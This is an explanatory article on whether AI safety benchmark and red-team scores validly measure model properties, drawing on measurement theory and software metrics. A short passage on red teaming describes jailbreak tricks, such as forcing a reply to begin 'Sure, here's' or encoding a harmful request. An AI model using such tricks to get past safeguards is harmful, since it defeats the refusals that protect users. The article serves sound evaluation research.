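# Representational Measurement Theory and the Validity of AI Safety Evaluation Scores

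## What a safety score is and how it is produced

An AI safety score is a number that summarises how an AI system behaved on a test for harmful or unwanted behaviour. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and to check whether a new safeguard works. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which produce text in reply to a written request (a prompt) and increasingly also run software, browse the web and send messages on a user's behalf. Representational measurement theory is a much older body of work, from mathematics, philosophy and psychology, on when a number can legitimately represent a property of a thing. It is relevant to safety scores because people who quote a score usually want to make a claim about the model, but the score is only the result of a particular test.

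### From prompts to a number

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful prompts to a fictional chatbot called Heron and reports that Heron refused 92 of them. That count depends on many decisions.

The evaluator begins by collecting prompts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standardised tests) for language models and found that 43.3% contained items the developers wrote by hand, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, and 31.2% contained items that a language model generated. The shares overlap because many developers mix their sources.

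Next the evaluator fixes the configuration: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), the maximum length of a response, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Because of this randomness, Heron may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the response as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system, P the prompt and φ the configuration.

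A judge then looks at the response alongside the prompt and returns a verdict, J(R; P), which is either 1 or 0. In Heron's test let 1 stand for a refusal. The score is the average verdict over the n prompts:

score = (1/n) × [J(R₁; P₁) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] = 92/100 = 0.92

The judge may be a person, a rule that searches the response for set phrases, or another language model. People and models usually work from a rubric, the written criteria and levels for grading a response, and the score depends heavily on its wording. If Heron declines to write a phishing email but explains what makes such emails convincing, one rubric will count the response as a refusal and another as a failure. Developers often use their own rules as the rubric. In the system card for GPT-5, the document that reports the model's tests, OpenAI describes using language models to grade each completion on a metric called not_unsafe,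 meaning that the output does not violate the company's policy.

Many published scores are also averaged over several datasets. Suppose Heron also refuses 60 of 100 prompts about self-harm. With equal weights, the combined score is 76%. Giving the original set three times the weight raises the score to 84% for the same responses. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, found composite scores weighted equally, by domain, or by difficulty, as well as rules that change how the other results count when an integrity check fails.

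### Entity, attribute and metric

This procedure involves an entity, an attribute and a metric. The *entity* is the thing being measured, here Heron with its settings, system prompt and tools. The *attribute* is the property the score is supposed to measure, such as the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The *metric* is the rule that assigns the number, here the share of responses the judge marks as refusals.

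The entity being scored could be the underlying model or the whole product. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reported an automated alignment assessment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's level of alignment would be similar because the two share an underlying model. That inference is reasonable if the entity is the underlying model, but users interact with the whole product. Anthropic describes the later Fable 5.1 as having extra classifiers that block some requests, including some harmless ones, and it ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1. How well those results describe Fable 5.1 depends on how much the classifiers change the behaviour being measured.

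A metric can just as easily fail to measure the attribute it is meant to measure. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an evaluator defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and a computer could apply it without error, but it has nothing to do with safety. Real cases are subtler, as with the metrics Solanke lists under refusal and compliance rates. Some reward refusing harmful requests, some penalise refusing safe ones, and others reward abstaining under uncertainty. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another, even though their names sound alike.

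### Benchmark scores and red-team scores

A benchmark score comes from a set of test items that the evaluator gives to every model in the same way. In red teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make the system misbehave. They might add a line telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", or encode the request so that its wording no longer looks harmful. The usual summary is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which the judge ruled that an attempt succeeded. The rate therefore depends on the attackers' skill and number of attempts as well as on the system.

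Red teaming does not have to produce a number. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that it often serves as an existence proof, since a single transcript of a model giving dangerous help shows that the failure is possible, however often it happens. Their criticisms concern comparisons of rates calculated from red-teaming results.

The term "red-team testing" is not used consistently. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from a network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing from its scope and counts automated refusal tests as red-team testing, so Heron's 100 prompts would probably count too. For measurement, the important difference is between giving every system the same inputs and adapting the inputs until a system fails.

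### Three claims from one number

People use a figure like Heron's 92% to make claims about what happened on the test, what the model is like, or what it will do when the public uses it. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on standard care. Saying that these patients survived at these rates is a descriptive claim, and saying that patients in general would do so is an inferential one. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluative claim, because it also depends on whether three-year survival alone, without side effects or cost, is the right thing to judge by.

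The descriptive claim about Heron is that on a certain date, in a certain configuration, the judge marked 92 of 100 responses as refusals. Establishing this requires only good records. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the exact model version and access date, the inference settings and random seeds, and the verbatim system prompt, judge version and rubric. Even with all these records, the claim covers only how the judge marked the responses, not whether Heron really refused.

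"Heron tends to refuse harmful requests" is a claim about a property, and supporting it requires, among other things, a defined population of requests from which the evaluator drew the 100. If the draw was random, ordinary statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 96% for the refusal rate across that population. If the evaluator used whatever prompts were at hand, the interval doesn't describe any defined population. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on such convenience samples and another 27.0% did so in part. Better statistical models can make the interval more precise, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) showed with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, but the evaluator still needs to define the population.

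The property claim also requires a judge that identifies refusals accurately, and some reason to think that refusals on this test reflect the attribute in question. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would score 100%. It always refuses harmful requests but has no ability to tell them from harmless ones, so whether its score reflects the attribute depends on which of these the test is meant to measure. Reporting a second rate helps distinguish the two, as when Anthropic reports Claude Opus 5's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests together with its rate of needless refusals on benign ones.

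The claim about use, that Heron will rarely help anyone do harm, requires facts that no test of the model contains. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for one of them, the frequency with which each kind of request arrives:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence among real queries

If one query in 1,000 is harmful in the way the test prompts are, Heron's figure is 0.08 × 0.001, or 8 harmful answers per 100,000 queries. A service handling ten million queries a day would give 800 harmful answers daily. With real data, this correction can turn similar refusal rates into very different exposure estimates. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 84.8% of benchmark prompts about violence and extremism and 80.6% of those about sexual content. Its estimated exposure was 0.12% of queries for violence and 1.15% for sexual content, largely because sexual content was over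 seven times as common in WildChat, a collection of about a million real user interactions.

The correction assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as it fails on test prompts of the same category. That assumption can fail when users rephrase and persist, or when an operator installs a different system prompt. The result measures how often the model answers badly, not how much harm its answers cause. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat is a biased sample of what people ask.

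OpenAI's recent documents contain all three kinds of claim. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it built its challenging prompts around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI supported claims about use by piloting a separate check that estimates rates of behaviour on conversations resembling recent user traffic. In the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI makes a bolder claim about the model itself, concluding from better responses to challenging and red-team requests that it is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

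### How developers build safety benchmarks now

Yu and colleagues provide the broadest picture of current practice, having coded 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38% of the benchmarks explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard. About two-thirds (68%) rely on isolated single-turn interactions, with one prompt and one response, although many real conversations run much longer. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, and 89% use a fixed dataset. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

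These percentages are less precise than they look because the benchmarks are not a random sample. Yu and colleagues searched the main conferences and a preprint library by keyword, then coded benchmarks in batches until they found no new patterns. This is a sensible way to identify kinds of problems, but they ask readers to treat the counts as indicative trends.

Bean and colleagues cover language-model benchmarks of all kinds, and only 8.1% of those they reviewed concern alignment. They found a definition of the target phenomenon in 78.2% of papers. This is compatible with the 38% above, because writing down a definition is much easier than anchoring it in something outside the paper. Of those definitions, 47.8% covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measures its target, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or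 statistical tests to compare results. Here too the coding involved judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement after correction for chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

Newer tests have begun to assess more than single replies. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. These benchmarks let the evaluator examine what the system does as well as what it writes. An agent might refuse to describe malware but still run a command that downloads and launches it. However, most of these tests run in sandboxes, which are closed environments with a limited range of possible actions.

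*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety benchmarks. The five were recruited through professional contacts and social media, so their answers may not represent developers in general. They hoped that benchmarks would track progress and hold companies to account. Yet none described using published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems; those in industry relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback. Some did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published, and only one updated a benchmark regularly. Another, who works on mental health, reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which responses were harmful. Some of the five regarded such disagreement as an error that training could remove. Others thought it reflected real differences about what safety is. If they are right, a single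 "harmfulness" score may not measure a single attribute.

Standards bodies are also at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

A score such as Heron's 92% is easy to produce and, with good records, easy to defend as an account of what happened on the test. It is harder to justify reading the score as a measurement of a property of the model, and to establish whether knowing that property helps predict what the model will do in use. The computer scientist Norman Fenton separated the same two problems for software metrics, calling them internal and external validation. Under representational measurement theory, internal validation requires that the order of the numbers, and whatever else we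 read into them, match comparisons we can observe between the systems themselves.

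## When a number represents a property

Representational measurement theory grew partly out of a dispute over whether sensations can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee from its physical-science and psychology sections to consider the question. Its 19 members debated for seven years and ended about as divided as they began. Their test case was the sone scale, which assigns numbers to how loud a tone seems to a listener. One member held that a law relating sensation to the strength of a stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add one sensation to another. The same objection can be raised against safety scores, which evaluators routinely add and average even though it is far from clear what adding two amounts of safety would mean.

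Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered the committee by broadening the definition of measurement to the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, with different rules producing different kinds of scale. This definition covers nearly any use of numbers as labels, including those on football shirts, so it cannot settle whether a score represents a property. But Stevens also remarked that scales are possible only because what people can do with objects, such as sorting and ranking them, has a parallel in what they can do with numerals. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), in the *Introduction* to *Foundations of Measurement*, formalized that parallel mathematically to determine which observable facts about a set of objects would justify a given use of numbers.

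### The representation condition

An *empirical relational system* is a set of entities together with observable relations among them. For rods, the relation might be "at least as long as", which anyone can check by laying two rods side by side with one pair of ends aligned. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) suggests "is at least as capable as" for AI systems. For Heron, the fictional chatbot that refused 92 of 100 harmful prompts, a suitable relation would be "refuses harmful requests at least as consistently as". Suppose reviewers observe this relation by reading two chatbots' replies to the same requests and judging whether one refused more consistently or both were equally consistent.

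A *numerical relational system* is a set of numbers together with relations among them, such as the real numbers with "greater than or equal to". Measurement links the two systems. It is a mapping, usually written φ, that gives each entity a number in such a way that the relations correspond. Writing a ≽ b for "a has at least as much of the attribute as b", the requirement is:

a ≽ b if and only if φ(a) ≥ φ(b)

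This is the *representation condition* for order. An empirical system may contain several relations R₁, …, Rₘ, some of them holding among three or more entities at once. The general condition pairs each Rᵢ with a numerical relation Sᵢ:

Rᵢ(a, b, …) if and only if Sᵢ(φ(a), φ(b), …)

Jørgensen states this condition for computer programs in *Software quality measurement*. Mathematicians call a mapping that satisfies it a homomorphism. Such a mapping can assign the same number to two entities, such as two rods of equal length.

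Both directions of the "if and only if" are necessary. If an evaluator required only that φ(a) ≥ φ(b) whenever a ≽ b, giving every chatbot a score of 50 would pass, because 50 is at least 50. The other direction requires that a ≽ b whenever φ(a) ≥ φ(b), which rules out giving Heron the same score as a chatbot that plainly refuses less.

The condition that numerical relations match empirical ones is also informative only if the empirical relation can be observed before anyone assigns numbers. If an evaluator decides which chatbot refuses more consistently by looking up their scores, the match is guaranteed and the evaluator learns nothing. The choice of numerical relations can make a match trivial too. Suppes and Zinnes point out that, for any finite set of entities, someone can always construct a matching numerical system if the numerical relations can be arbitrarily peculiar. A representation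 is useful when its numerical relations are familiar, such as order and addition, because ordinary arithmetic then leads to true conclusions about the entities.

Representational measurement theory relies mainly on two kinds of theorem. A *representation theorem* proves that if the observed relations between entities satisfy certain conditions (the axioms), then numbers can be assigned to the entities in a way that preserves those relations. An evaluator therefore knows to check the axioms before claiming to measure something. A *uniqueness theorem* proves how all such assignments are related to one another. An evaluator can use it to distinguish the features of the numbers that reflect the entities from those that reflect somebody's choice, such as whether to measure a table in inches or centimetres.

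Krantz and colleagues regard the axioms as empirical laws that contain no numbers. For the length of ordinary rods, these laws are so obvious that nobody tests them. In other fields they may be false, and testing them is the interesting work.

### Ranking

Luce and Narens (1981) describe a qualitative ordering of the objects as the basis of all measurement. For a finite set of entities, two axioms decide whether a numerical ranking is possible:

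- *Completeness*: for any two entities a and b, either a ≽ b or b ≽ a, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.

A mapping φ that satisfies the representation condition exists exactly when the relation is transitive and any two items are comparable under it. The relation must have both properties because "at least as great as" has them among the real numbers, and φ makes the two relations match.

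For the other half, we assign each entity a the number of entities at or below it, including itself. If a ≽ b, then by transitivity everything at or below b is also at or below a, so a's count is at least as large as b's. If a ≽ b is false, completeness implies b ≽ a, so everything at or below a is also at or below b. But b is at or below itself and not at or below a, so b's count is strictly larger. Therefore a ≽ b exactly when a's count is at least as large as b's.

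Reviewers might compare Heron with three other invented chatbots and find that Heron refuses most consistently, Egret and Ibis tie for second, and Stork comes last. If each chatbot's score is the number of chatbots ranked at or below it, including itself, Stork gets 1, Egret and Ibis each get 3, and Heron gets 4.

Krantz and colleagues run the proof slightly differently, counting groups of tied entities, which would give Stork 1, Egret and Ibis 2, and Heron 3. Both sets of numbers satisfy the representation condition, but Egret is twice as far from Stork as from Heron by the first count, and equally far from both by the second. The reviewers never compared distances, so neither result reflects anything they observed. According to the uniqueness theorem, all strictly increasing changes to the numbers, and only those, produce an equally good mapping. For example, Heron could score 92, Egret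 and Ibis 60, and Stork 10.

Either axiom can fail. Heron might refuse more consistently on weapons and Egret on self-harm, and the reviewers might decline to say which is better overall. Perrier expects this to happen with AI capability and suggests partial or multi-dimensional orderings instead of a single scale. A single number would hide the reviewers' doubt, since any two numbers can be ranked. Transitivity can fail too. Krantz and colleagues describe a shopper who prefers a to b and b to c on quality, ignoring small differences in price, but prefers c to a because the price difference between them is too large to ignore. Safety comparisons can also be circular, in which case no set of scores can represent them.

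A less obvious failure comes from the limits of observation. Three rods b, c and d may differ so slightly that b looks equal to c and c looks equal to d, although b is visibly longer than d. Numbers cannot represent this, because if b and c have the same number, and c and d do too, then b and d must also have the same number. The same problem arises with statistical tests. Suppose three chatbots refuse 92, 86 and 80 requests out of 100, each on its own random sample. At the usual 5% level, neither gap of six is statistically significant, but the gap of twelve is. If an evaluator reads "no significant difference" as "equally consistent", no ranking of the three chatbots can represent these results.

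With weights, people usually respond by building a more sensitive balance. Krantz and colleagues note that this tends to turn at least one of the apparent ties into a visible difference and bring the results closer to a proper ordering. People therefore keep assuming that weights have an underlying order and attribute the exceptions to the instrument. For chatbots, the obvious counterpart is to collect more prompts, but the evidence for an underlying order must also come from those prompts. If larger samples produced new contradictions instead of resolving the old ones, it would be hard to keep attributing them to the instrument.

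Reviewers may also contradict themselves when they repeat a comparison. One solution is to define a ≽ b to mean that a wins at least half of its comparisons with b. An exercise in the same chapter gives results for four options. Option a beats every rival in at least 65% of comparisons, d beats c in 60% and b in 68%, and c beats b in 61%. The majorities give the order a, d, c, b, even though no pair had a unanimous result. This rule does not guarantee transitivity, so transitivity has to be tested.

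The choice of entities affects how severely a trial tests transitivity. If a far exceeds b and b far exceeds c, it would be astonishing if a did not exceed c, so a trial on three chatbots of very different quality provides little support for transitivity. Chatbots of similar quality provide a better test, but ordinary error is then more likely to look like a violation. Krantz and colleagues offer no general rule for telling error from a real breakdown of the axioms, and they call the whole subject of error poorly understood.

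### Why lengths can be added

To justify adding the numbers assigned to entities, we need both a ranking of the entities and an observable operation on them that behaves like addition. For rods, that operation is laying them end to end in a straight line. Rods a and b laid this way make a longer rod, written a ∘ b, which we can compare with a third rod.

To measure with this operation, make many copies of a short rod and join them one after another. The results, one copy long, two copies long and so on, form what the theory calls a standard sequence. A ruler marked in millimetres is a standard sequence of a thousand or so members in convenient form. If a rod is longer than 480 one-millimetre copies and shorter than 481, its length is between 0.480 and 0.481 metres, and shorter copies would narrow the range further. Numbers assigned in this way respect the order of the rods and also satisfy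 a second condition:

φ(a ∘ b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

This justifies adding lengths. The sum of two numbers predicts what will happen when somebody puts the two rods together.

The procedure works only if joining rods has certain properties. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, list those that an experimenter could check. The total length must not depend on the order or grouping in which rods are joined. Attaching the same rod to both a and b must not change which is longer. A rod joined to a copy of itself must be longer than the rod alone.

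Two further axioms are harder to test. The first is that whenever a is longer than b, there is a rod short enough that b joined to it is still shorter than a. The second, the Archimedean axiom, is that enough copies of any rod, however short, will together be longer than any other rod. This seems trivial for rods, but for harm it is a substantive moral claim. Someone rejects it if they believe that helping once with a nerve agent is worse than any number of rude replies.

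The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz (1887) and the mathematician Otto Hölder (1901) laid the foundations of this theory. Narens and Luce (1986) summarise its uniqueness result, which is that any two such measures differ only by a positive multiplying factor, so choosing a unit fixes all the values. For example, a table twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in metres.

Even here, part of the representation is conventional. If φ adds when rods are joined, then e raised to the power φ multiplies, and Suppes and Zinnes consider that version just as valid mathematically. People prefer addition because it is convenient, but both versions depend on how the rods behave, which is not a matter of choice.

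Nor is it always necessary to count copies. Krantz and colleagues give an example with five rods, numbered from shortest to longest, whose unknown lengths are x₁ to x₅. Someone observes that rods 1 and 2 together are longer than rod 5, and that rods 1 and 5 together are longer than rods 3 and 4 together. It follows that

x₃ + x₄ < x₁ + x₅ < 2x₁ + x₂

Rods 3 and 4 are each longer than rod 2, so x₃ + x₄ is also greater than 2x₂. Combining these inequalities gives 2x₂ < 2x₁ + x₂, and hence x₂ < 2x₁. The shortest rod must therefore be more than half as long as the next shortest. This result requires no ruler or unit, because comparisons alone can narrow down the ratios between lengths if some of those comparisons involve combinations of rods.

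Developers do combine safeguards, but the refusal rates do not add. Suppose a filter placed in front of Heron lets through 10% of harmful requests, and Heron on its own answers 8% of harmful requests. If the requests that get past the filter are no harder for Heron to refuse than the rest, the combined system will answer 0.8%. The refusal rates are 90% and 92%, and their sum has no meaning here. The failure rates multiply, so their logarithms add. The assumption about difficulty may well be wrong, because a disguise that fools the filter could also fool Heron. An evaluator who wanted to treat safety as additive would have to name the operation that corresponds to addition and show that it meets the conditions for additive measurement.

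### Equal steps without joining

Psychologists rarely have an operation like joining rods end to end, so some influential writers concluded that fundamental measurement was impossible in psychology. *Additive conjoint measurement* does not require such an operation. When two factors jointly determine an ordering, researchers can use it to compare steps on one factor by trading them against steps on the other.

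Krantz and colleagues use the example of temperature and humidity, which together make a day more or less uncomfortable. Suppose, with invented figures, that people find 30° at 40% humidity exactly as uncomfortable as 27° at 70%. Going from 27° to 30° must then add as much discomfort as going from 40% to 70% humidity. Suppose they also find 27° at 40% exactly as uncomfortable as 24° at 70%. Going from 24° to 27° then matches the same change in humidity, so the two temperature steps must be equal in discomfort. We can establish this without combining two discomforts or assigning a number to either. Repeating the procedure marks off more equal steps, much as copies of a short rod mark off a ruler.

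All this assumes that the effects of temperature and humidity add, which can be tested. The ranking of temperatures must be the same at every humidity, and the ranking of humidities the same at every temperature, a condition called independence. The matches must also be consistent with one another. For example, if 27° at 40% feels the same as 30° at 15%, then 24° at 40% must feel the same as 27° at 15%. If people report otherwise, the additive model is wrong.

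When enough conditions of this kind hold, there are two scales, φ₁ for the first factor and φ₂ for the second, such that

(a₁, a₂) ≽ (b₁, b₂) if and only if φ₁(a₁) + φ₂(a₂) ≥ φ₁(b₁) + φ₂(b₂)

The uniqueness theorem lets us choose only a unit shared by both scales and a zero point for each. Ratios of differences are therefore fixed, even though the observations were all judgments of more, less or equal.

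Perrier suggests the method for AI properties that trade off against each other, such as performance and efficiency. It could also apply to refusals, with the chatbot as the first factor, the style of attack as the second, and the combinations ordered by how consistently the chatbot refuses. Independence then requires the chatbots to keep the same ranking under every style. If Heron refuses more consistently than Egret on plainly worded requests but less consistently on encoded ones, independence fails, and no additive scale can give each chatbot one fixed level of resistance.

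The evaluator would learn from such a failure that resistance to plain requests and resistance to encoded ones are probably different attributes that need separate scores. Krantz and colleagues prefer testing axioms one at a time to fitting a whole scale at once, because a systematic violation usually shows what is wrong with the model.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

Uniqueness theorems are the standard way to classify measures. An *admissible transformation* is a change to all the numbers that leaves the representation intact, and the *scale type* of a measure depends on which changes are admissible. Stevens proposed the first four types below, and Suppes and Zinnes added the absolute scale.

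| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one replacement | code numbers for types of failure | same or different |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | order |
| Interval | x → αx + β, with α > 0 | temperature in Celsius | ratios of differences |
| Ratio | x → αx, with α > 0 | length | ratios |
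| Absolute | x → x only | number of people in a room | the number itself |

Stevens classified counting as the most basic ratio scale, but Suppes and Zinnes call it an absolute scale because a person who counts seven people has no unit left to choose. Luce and Suppes also call it absolute. The absolute classification fits the definition better, because replacing 7 with 14 would report a different number of people.

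Scale type depends on the observable facts about the property being measured, and the numbers alone don't reveal it. A spring balance has evenly spaced marks, but Suppes and Zinnes explain that it measures mass on a ratio scale because of the properties of mass. If the observable facts about mass amounted only to an ordering, the same dial would yield an ordinal scale. Likewise, the even spacing of a safety score from 0 to 100 is no evidence that the step from 60 to 70 represents as much safety as the step from 80 to 90.

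Perrier treats a model's leaderboard rank as ordinal, and training time and energy use as ratio-scaled. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models in which passes and failures depend on the test-taker's ability and the properties of each item.

Scale types matter because they limit what people can sensibly say with the numbers. Under the rule given by Suppes and Zinnes, a numerical statement is *meaningful* only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation. Suppose the maximum temperature was 100 °F yesterday and 110 °F today, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius, these temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is thus true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius. Ratios of differences, however, are the same in both scales. If three successive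 days reach 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second whether measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

The rule applies to whole statements, so there is no list of permitted operations for each scale type. The statement that January's average temperature was higher than February's is meaningful, because changing the unit and the zero point affects both averages in the same way. But a claim that the temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third is not meaningful. With readings of 1, 2 and 2, the claim is true, since 1 + 2 is more than 2. If the zero point is moved so that every reading drops by one, the claim becomes false, since 0 + 1 is not more than 1.

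Even comparing averages is unsafe on an ordinal scale. If someone renumbers the severity grades in a red-team rubric but keeps them in the same order, the average that was higher can become the lower one. Medians keep their position in the ranking. Stevens wrote that, strictly, means and standard deviations ought not to be used with ordinal scales, but that researchers who used them often got fruitful results and a ban would probably do no good. He asked only for caution in drawing conclusions, since the error grows as the steps between grades become more unequal. His position is reasonable when other evidence can expose a bad conclusion, but less so when the average is the only evidence, as it may be in a decision about releasing a model.

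### What kind of measure a percentage is

We can classify Heron's 92% in two ways, depending on what we take it to represent. As a report of the test, it is on an absolute scale. The empirical relation is "had at least as large a share of its responses marked as refusals as", the shares match it perfectly, and no other numbers can replace them. (Writing 0.92 for 92% changes only the notation.) If the judge marked 46 of Egret's responses to the same 100 requests as refusals, it is meaningful to say that Heron had exactly twice as many marked refusals.

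The claim that Heron is twice as safe as Egret requires a ratio scale of safety, which the count does not supply. Suppose the evaluator adds 100 requests so crude that every chatbot refuses them. Heron now has 192 refusals out of 200, or 96%, and Egret has 146, or 73%. Neither chatbot has changed and their order is the same, but the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.3. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) makes the general point that an aggregate score depends on both the benchmark and the system, and so is not an estimate of what the system can do.

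Claims about improvement have the same problem. Suppose one developer raises a chatbot's refusal rate from 50% to 60%, and another raises a different chatbot's from 90% to 98%. The first developer gained more in percentage points (10 against 8), but eliminated only a fifth of the failures, while the second eliminated four-fifths. On the logarithmic scale suggested by the filter example (minus the natural logarithm of the failure rate), the gains are 0.22 and 1.61, so the second is about seven times the first. Both scales rank the four refusal rates identically. If the observable facts about the attribute support only a ranking, the theory gives no reason to prefer either scale, and these numbers can't determine which developer improved safety more. Estimating how many harmful answers each chatbot would give in use might settle which improvement matters more, but would require further data.

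Even to treat the refusal rate as an ordinal measure of the tendency to refuse harmful requests, an evaluator needs comparisons of that tendency that do not come from the score, and the rates must put the chatbots in the same order as those comparisons. If another reasonable set of requests would reverse the order, the percentage may represent nothing beyond the count of refusals. It also matters which attribute the evaluator names, because a program that refuses everything belongs at the top of a scale of refusing but at the bottom of a scale of telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

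Jørgensen finds the same gap in software engineering. Users can report whether a program satisfies them, and the proportion of satisfied users preserves the relation "satisfies a larger share of its users than". But Jørgensen asks why anyone would call this software quality. Jørgensen also questions the measurement itself, because one user's "very satisfied" may not mean the same as another's, and the satisfaction of different kinds of user, such as maintainers and end users, would be difficult to combine into a single figure for quality.

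The closest human parallel to AI evaluation is ability and achievement testing, which makes up most of what people call psychological measurement. The examiner counts correct answers and adjusts the total against the results of a comparison group. Luce and Suppes leave this testing out of their survey because, they say, it has no axioms and is not representational measurement of an attribute. Krantz and colleagues are more accepting of stand-ins such as skin resistance for anxiety or hours without food for hunger. They think it is sensible to use these while nobody has a deeper analysis, but a mistake to treat them as definitions of anxiety or hunger.

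One can also defend such numbers by what they predict. Suppes and Zinnes observe that a kitchen scale is trustworthy because somebody has checked its readings against an established measure of mass. Mental tests and questionnaires often have no established measure to check against. Their users can still declare that the reading is only a count, and there is no logical objection to this because counting always gives an absolute scale. But then the instrument is justified only by what it can predict, as when a test score forecasts success in college. A developer who defended Heron's 92% this way would not have to show that it represents any property of Heron, but would need data from outside the test showing that chatbots with higher scores go on to give less harmful help to real users.

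## Fenton's two kinds of validation in software metrics

Programmers had been counting lines of code for more than twenty years before Norman Fenton's first book on software metrics came out in 1991. *Software Metrics: Successes, Failures, and New Directions* reports that in the late 1960s organisations routinely judged programmers by lines written per month and programs by defects per thousand lines. Many other metrics followed, and they often disagreed. Fenton and Bieman (2015), in *Software Metrics*, the third edition of that first book, describe managers who have several measures of the same thing and find that one supports a decision while another counts against it. Engineers also adopted metrics simply because someone eminent had recommended them.

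Fenton blamed much of the confusion on a lack of validation, and distinguished two senses in which people used the word. *Internal validation* means showing that a metric properly represents the attribute it is meant to measure. *External validation* means showing that it is related to some other attribute of practical importance, such as how often a program fails. *A philosophy for software measurement* (Baker, Bieman and colleagues, 1990), which Fenton co-wrote, drew the same distinction. Fenton also reserved the word "measure" for metrics that pass the internal test. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, a page on Fenton's university website, describes a metric as only a proposed measure.

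### Lines of code as a measure of length

To validate a metric internally, an evaluator names the entity and the attribute, writes down what people already accept about the attribute, and checks that the numbers agree. Briand, El Emam and Morasca (1995), in *Theoretical and Empirical Validation of Software Product Measures*, begin this process for program size with statements that use no numbers. Joining two programs gives a program at least as large as either of them, the order of joining does not affect the size of the result, and an empty program is smaller than any other.

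Fenton and Bieman treat length in a similar way. If program P has 120 lines and program Q has 80, writing Q after P gives a program of 200 lines. In general, if m is the line count and P;Q is the joined program,

m(P;Q) = m(P) + m(Q)

A longer program also gets a higher count. Joining two texts is therefore like laying two rods end to end, and the line count is a valid measure of length as long as everybody counts the same way. This condition matters because Fenton's web page reports that different counting rules can change the total for the same programming language by a factor of up to five.

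It is less clear whether the line count also measures *size*. On the web page, Fenton denies that it does, because length is only one aspect of size, alongside functionality and complexity. Sixteen years later, Fenton and Bieman call the same count a valid measure of program size. The two statements seem to differ only in what "size" means, but that difference changes whether the metric counts as valid.

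The line count fails as a measure of complexity. A 300-line table of settings is longer than a 40-line routine full of nested loops, but most programmers would call the routine more complex. When a metric conflicts with people's understanding like this, Briand and colleagues allow the analyst either to revise the description of the attribute or to accept that the metric measures something else. Revising is sometimes right, since a first attempt may be careless. But an analyst who revised after every conflict would end up with a description copied from the metric, and checking the metric against it would be worthless.

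Briand and colleagues also consider these descriptions subjective, because they depend on the working environment, the goal and the viewpoint of the people who write them. A metric that is internally valid in one company may not be in another. The same would apply to a measure of harmfulness if two AI developers disagreed about which of two replies was worse.

### Prediction systems

Most people who use software care more about its reliability or ease of maintenance than about its length. El Emam (2000), in *A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics*, explains that engineers often can't measure these qualities directly until late in a project, but can measure code much earlier. An externally validated code metric can therefore serve as an early warning. El Emam also requires that a new metric improve on existing ones, for instance by predicting better or being easier to collect.

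One possible reason for such a relation is that a program's structure affects how hard people have to think when they work on it, and people make more mistakes when they have to think harder. El Emam doesn't expect the relation to be very strong, because other things cause faults too. For example, some studies found that engineers under high stress produced more faults.

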